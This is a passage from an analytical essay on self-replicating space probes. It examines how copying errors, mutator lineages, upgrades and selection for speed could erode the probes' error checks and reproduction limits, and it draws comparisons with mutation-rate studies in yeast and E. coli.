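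A fleet's average error rate can also hide a bad branch. Suppose the thousand probes in one system make a harmful error in every hundred copies, while the rest of the fleet keeps to the designed rate. The fleet's average is then only one harmful error in a hundred million copies. Competition would remove most of the bad branch within a few hundred generations in a well-mixed fleet, but the branch can persist in a system that newcomers seldom reach because it has no better competitors there.

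Not even unlimited selection would keep every branch sound. Jain and Nagar show that in an infinitely large population, mutators take over only if f exceeds ΔU. Below that threshold they settle at a share of about f/ΔU, because new ones keep replacing those that selection removes. If f is 1% of U and each mutator raises the error rate tenfold, about one probe in a thousand would be a mutator. (At the designed rate, it would take on the order of 10¹⁴ generations to reach that share.)

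The fate of a bad branch depends on how high its error rate is. When new errors and selection are in balance, a fraction exp(−U/s) of the population is free of harmful errors. With an s of 0.01 and a U of 0.001, that is about 900 of the thousand probes in a sealed system, and selection within the system can keep the design largely intact. With a U of 0.05, it is only about seven probes, and ordinary accidents would soon eliminate them. Muller's ratchet would then click repeatedly. If the errors also reduced the number of probes, each further click would come sooner, a process biologists call mutational meltdown. Such a branch would probably die out, as some of the bacterial lines with very high error rates did.

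A moderately bad branch could be more dangerous because it would survive. At a U of 0.001, a system of 1,000 probes makes about one harmful error per generation. If one in 100,000 of these errors disables a limit on reproduction, as assumed earlier, that would happen about once every 100,000 generations in a single system, and about once every 1,000 generations in a branch that had spread to 100 systems.

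The two sides of the old dispute about probes are partly addressing different questions. Sagan and Newman feared what one lineage in billions might do, while Wiley's examples of reliable computer memory are mainly about how well a typical copy turns out. He also addresses the exceptions, arguing that a highly intelligent probe should notice when one of its offspring is "severely and harmfully abnormal". Such a probe might well catch a predator. But a new mutator works as well as its parent, and its descendants may work perfectly for thousands of generations. To find it, the parent would have to test the daughter's checker, for instance by giving it blueprints with deliberate errors and seeing whether it rejected them.

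### Routes that bypass copying

So far f has included only faults that arise while a probe copies its blueprint. Faults that reach the blueprint or its checker in other ways add to the total, and any one kind could easily be more common than 10⁻¹⁷ per copy.

Stored data decays even if a probe never copies itself. Wiley points out that a computer's working memory constantly leaks charge, so the computer has to rewrite every bit thousands of times a second. A probe would probably store its blueprint in more stable memory, but it would still have to find and correct radiation damage. In the earlier example of a blueprint stored in three copies, 50 years without a daily vote led to about 0.001 errors, and 500 years would lead to about 0.1.

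If the voting hardware had failed in one probe in a million, those probes would add about 10⁻⁹ errors per copy to the fleet's average, a million times the designed rate. Checking each copy against the builders' original check value should catch nearly all of these errors. Limiting the number of generations would not help, because the hardware damage builds up over years rather than with each copy.

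Construction defects are usually less serious, because they leave the plans for the next checker intact. The exception is a worn tool that spoils every checker and also makes an equally bad replacement for itself. A lineage with such a tool behaves like a mutator, even though no digit of its blueprint has changed. If this happened once in a billion copies, it would be a hundred million times as common as the copying faults assumed above. It would also be easier to fix, because the correct plans would survive until errors missed by the bad checkers damaged them.

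Deliberate redesign may be the fastest route to decay. In Barlow's scheme, each colony reports to the one that founded it and receives new instructions in return. He would also like to send out upgrades, by radio or on small, fast probes that carry only data, but he warns that accepting them would make colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. A bad upgrade can reach every colony that accepts it without having to spread by copying. The usual checks would not stop it, because even a legitimate upgrade has to come with new check values.

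Suppose the builders send one upgrade every thousand years, and one upgrade in 10,000 weakens the checks without anybody noticing. The example fleet's 10⁴ generations last 500,000 years, long enough for 500 upgrades, so there is about a 5% chance that one of them lowers accuracy throughout the fleet. Over the same period, copying at the designed rate has about a 0.01% chance of producing even one probe with a faulty checker. But an upgrade could also restore a check that a branch had lost, which copying errors would almost never do.

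Barlow would let the project end if nobody was left to direct it. Every hundred years, the colonies nearest Earth would ask whether to continue, and after a thousand years without a positive answer they would pass on an order to stop building replicating probes. If every colony obeyed, the fleet would stop copying long before its error rate could decay. Colonies would be least likely to obey if copying errors had already damaged their instructions for following the order.

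## Would selection strip out costly checks?

A probe that skips checking may replicate sooner, because checking takes time, energy and memory. We have ignored these demands so far, which meant that a variant that dropped a check could spread only by luck.

Suppose the last layer of checking slows replication by a fraction c and prevents ΔU harmful errors per copy. A variant without that layer leaves about a fraction c more descendants, and in a clonal fleet its lineage eventually loses ΔU to the extra errors. Its net advantage is about

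c − ΔU,

and selection favours the variant once this exceeds 1/Ne.

If c is 10⁻⁶ and ΔU is 10⁻¹², the check's disadvantage is a million times larger than its benefit. The table shows the chance that a variant without the check takes over, relative to the chance for a variant with no effect.

| Ne | Threshold, 1/Ne | Relative chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.003 | 1.0003 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 |
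| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 |

With an Ne of 330, the benefit and the disadvantage of the checks are both too small for selection to overcome drift. With an Ne of 10⁹, the benefit is still a thousand times too small for selection to act on, but the disadvantage is a thousand times larger than the threshold. So a large effective population lowers the drift barrier, but it can also let selection remove the checks that keep a designed error rate below that barrier.

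Isolation instead weakens selection. If newcomers are rare and whole systems often die out, the example fleet's drift barrier rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so a gain of 10⁻⁶ is too small for selection to favor reliably.

### Where the stripping stops

Selection stops removing layers when the next one to be removed prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose Freitas's 107,000-ton probe stored its blueprint in magnetic core memory at ten tonnes a copy, and building time rose in proportion to mass. Each extra pair of copies would then slow replication by about 0.02%. With a raw error rate of 10⁻⁶ per bit, the choices are as follows.

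| Change in number of copies | Extra harmful errors, ΔU | Time saved, c | Selection in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine to seven | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Favours the change |
| Seven to five | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Favours the change |
| Five to three | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Opposes the change |

A well-mixed fleet would tend towards five copies and an error rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times its floor when accuracy is free.

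With better memory, checking would take far less time. In a copying generation of fifty years, a c of 10⁻⁶ is a delay of 26 minutes, but a present-day computer can check the whole blueprint in seconds. Ten seconds is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of a generation, slightly above the threshold for a well-mixed fleet. On Kowald's figures of 500 years for building and 500 for travel, ten seconds is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a generation, which is below the threshold. Builders could remove even this delay by running the check during a slower factory task, such as smelting.

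A variant that saves checking time must arise before selection can favour it, and in an accurate fleet such variants would be very rare. Many checker faults would save no time, because a check that runs in full but misses errors takes as long as a sound one. If time-saving faults occurred once in 10¹¹ copies, a well-mixed fleet would wait about 50 million generations, or 2.5 billion years, for one that went on to take over. With drift alone, the wait would be 2,000 times longer.

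The takeover would also be slow. Over the 10⁴ generations of the example fleet's expansion, an advantage of 10⁻⁶ increases a variant's share relative to its rivals by only 1%. A check would have to slow replication by at least 10⁻⁴ for selection to make much difference in that time.

### Does accuracy cost living things anything?

Biologists disagree about whether greater accuracy has a drawback that matters. Lynch thinks drift alone can explain where mutation rates stop falling. Sung and colleagues argue specifically against the idea that the need to copy quickly limits accuracy. They cite evidence that copying can become more accurate without significantly slowing cell division. They also note that bacteria divide quickly despite their low mutation rates, and that species with larger genomes don't divide more slowly, though they would if DNA copying limited how fast cells divide.

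The evidence on cell division is weaker than it seems. *E. coli* has an Ne of 1.8 × 10⁸, so selection should act on disadvantages as small as about six parts in a billion. An experiment that could detect a 0.1% change in growth would miss some that are more than 100,000 times larger.

The comparison across species is better evidence for Lynch and Sung. Mutation rates fall about fivefold with each tenfold increase in Ne. If the burden of accuracy alone set the rate, it would settle where the burden of further improvement outweighed the benefit, whatever the population size. To explain the pattern, that burden would also have to fall as Ne rises. Liu and Zhang's 2021 yeast study, *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, suggests how this might happen in animals. Human reproductive cells divide more times per generation than those of mice, which may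 make accuracy a greater burden for humans. It is less clear why the burden would vary with Ne among single-celled species.

Liu and Zhang estimate that yeast makes 0.0017 single-letter mutations in its functional DNA per generation, over 3,000 times their estimate of the drift barrier. That gap alone doesn't show that more accurate copying has a drawback, because the mutation rate would also stop falling far above 1/Ne if every available improvement were tiny. But they also found that deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, lowered the mutation rate by 42% in their test, a large improvement that yeast has not evolved.

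If that reduction holds across the genome, the deletion would prevent about 0.0007 mutations per generation. If most of these were harmful, the advantage in a clonal population would be thousands of times larger than 1/Ne, which is about 10⁻⁷ for yeast. Free recombination would cut the advantage to about a fiftieth, but that is still more than a hundred times 1/Ne, so selection would outweigh drift. Something else must favour keeping the gene. *PSP2* helps starving cells recycle their contents, and cells without it grow more slowly in some media, though faster in others. If losing the gene directly reduced fitness by a tenth of a per cent, that would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

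The study also compared seven natural yeast strains. Their mutation rates varied at least 300 times less than expected if selection didn't oppose mutations that lower the rate. Liu and Zhang cannot tell whether selection opposes these mutations because greater accuracy directly reduces fitness or because it leaves fewer helpful mutations. They think the direct effect is more likely to keep the rate above the barrier, since the benefit of helpful mutations comes and goes.

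In *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* (2025), Green, Richards and colleagues found similar antimutators in *E. coli*. They measured mutation rates in strains that each lacked one of ten related genes, most of them little studied for their effect on mutation. Four strains had significantly lower rates. Deleting one of these genes, *nudJ*, cut the rate about sixfold in sparse cultures and about twofold in dense ones. The bacteria grew as fast as before, but dense cultures reached a smaller final population.

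A second mutation restored the original mutation rate without restoring the population size, which suggests that greater accuracy did not itself cause the smaller population. Green and colleagues also point out that a gene may raise the mutation rate in the laboratory but not in the wild, so their antimutators do not by themselves refute the drift-barrier hypothesis.

On balance, drift better explains the trend across species, but the yeast deletion is good evidence that direct costs keep at least one species' mutation rate above its drift barrier. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, a review, also treats drift and selection as compatible explanations. However, the biological evidence is of little use for estimating c in a probe. Losing *PSP2* or *nudJ* may be harmful because the gene has other functions, whereas builders could design a checking routine that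 does nothing else.

### Would a race for new systems reward speed?

The first probe to reach an empty star gets to settle it, so selection should favour speed more strongly at the frontier than in a full system. But a small saving would rarely determine which probe arrives first. The edge of the example fleet is 600 copying generations from its centre, and over that distance a c of 10⁻⁶ gives a lead of 11 days. If each build took a year more or less by chance, the accumulated variation would be about 24 years.

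Timing matters more, because a faster variant benefits at once, whereas its extra errors do their harm later. Suppose each error lowers fitness by 1% and a new system fills up in ten doublings. By the time the next founder leaves, a variant that dropped a check has gained about 10c in fitness and lost only about half of ΔU. Over that period, selection favours keeping the check only if ΔU is more than about 20c, while in a long-settled system ΔU only has to exceed c. Selection at the frontier therefore favours dropping some checks that it would preserve in the interior, but with single founders, drift there outweighs selection for all but very large savings.

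Speed and accuracy do not always conflict. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, can slow down by a factor of 100 to 10,000 after adding a wrong letter, according to *Conditioning as a route to stereotyped behavior in growing populations* (2026). Removing the wrong letter, which is called proofreading, takes time but avoids a longer delay. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) simulates such an enzyme under selection that favored only fast copying. The enzyme still evolved proofreading, and its error rate fell.

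Biswas and Mahadevan (2026), in *When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each new letter is wrong with probability μ, and a wrong letter stalls copying for a random time. Proofreading removes the latest letter, right or wrong, after another random time. A small amount of proofreading reduces errors whenever the average stall is longer than the normal wait between letters. If stalls account for nearly all the copying time, it also saves time provided that

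CV > √(2μ − 1),

where CV is the standard deviation of the stall time divided by its mean. Any variation is enough if fewer than half of the letters are wrong.

When errors are rare, stalls have to be long before they dominate the copying time. Suppose all the waiting times are exponentially distributed, and a letter takes as long to arrive as the enzyme normally waits before it can add another. Under the general formula of Biswas and Mahadevan, stalls must then last about 1/√μ times as long as a normal wait, where μ is the error rate per letter. For one error in 100,000 letters, that is about 300 times as long.

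A wrong bit doesn't slow down the copying of a computer file, but it could delay construction later. Selection for speed would then favor keeping the checks that catch common errors, but not the last layer of checking. With a ΔU of 10⁻¹², even if every error delayed a probe by a thousand generations, that layer would save an average of 10⁻⁹ of a generation per copy, a thousandth of the time it adds.

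### Making accuracy a condition of copying

The fragile design mentioned earlier, in which a probe can't build unless its checks have run, would remove the advantage of skipping them. Since a fault could imitate a signal of success, the next step should require the checker's result. For example, the builders could encrypt the blueprint so that a probe can recover the key only by combining a stored number with a 256-bit check value calculated from the entire encrypted file. A probe that skipped the calculation, or had one wrong digit in the file, would get the wrong key and could not read its instructions.

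With this lock, dropping the check has a disadvantage of nearly 1 instead of an advantage of 10⁻⁶. Selection can preserve the check even in a chain of single founders, because a probe that can't build leaves no descendants, whether or not it has rivals. Even if the lock stopped only one in a hundred unchecked builds, the disadvantage would be 1%, ten times the threshold in a sealed system of a thousand probes.

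Ellery and Eiben mention a replicator that any mutation would stop from copying itself. It would be a more extreme version of this lock. Their example comes from Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves and mutate.

Losing the lock can also bring an advantage. If wear disables the checker in one probe in a million, the lock stops those probes from building, although many would have made sound copies. A variant without the lock would gain about 10⁻⁶, the same as the variant that dropped its check in the first example. Spare checkers would reduce this gain.

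How well the lock works depends mainly on whether one fault can disable both it and the check. If they fail separately, a lineage can survive losing the check only if it has already lost the lock. If each fault has a chance f of occurring per copy, the chance of losing the lock and then the check within G generations is about (fG)²/2. For f = 10⁻¹¹ and G = 10⁴, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 10⁻⁷ for losing the check when there is no lock. But if one in a hundred faults that disable the check also disables the lock, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁹, roughly 200,000 times higher.

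Saving the key is one way to defeat both. Every probe has the same original blueprint, so the correct key is the same in every generation. A variant that stored the key and passed it on could open the lock without doing the calculation, and so could its descendants.

Builders could guard against this by making the lock test the checker each time. The lock could present the real blueprint among twenty others, half of them with deliberate errors, and open only if the checker classified every file correctly. A saved answer would fail, and a checker that answered at random would pass about once in two million attempts. The test would still miss mild faults in the checker. A checker that compared only 30 of the 256 bits in each check value would miss about one random error in a billion, so it would almost never fail the test. An encryption key doesn't have this weakness, because all 256 bits have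 to be right, so the two methods work better together.

The tests also take time. Twenty extra checks of ten seconds each take up about 10⁻⁷ of a fifty-year generation, which is a hundred times the threshold in a well-mixed fleet of a billion. Unless the tests ran alongside slower work, selection would favour variants that lost the lock.
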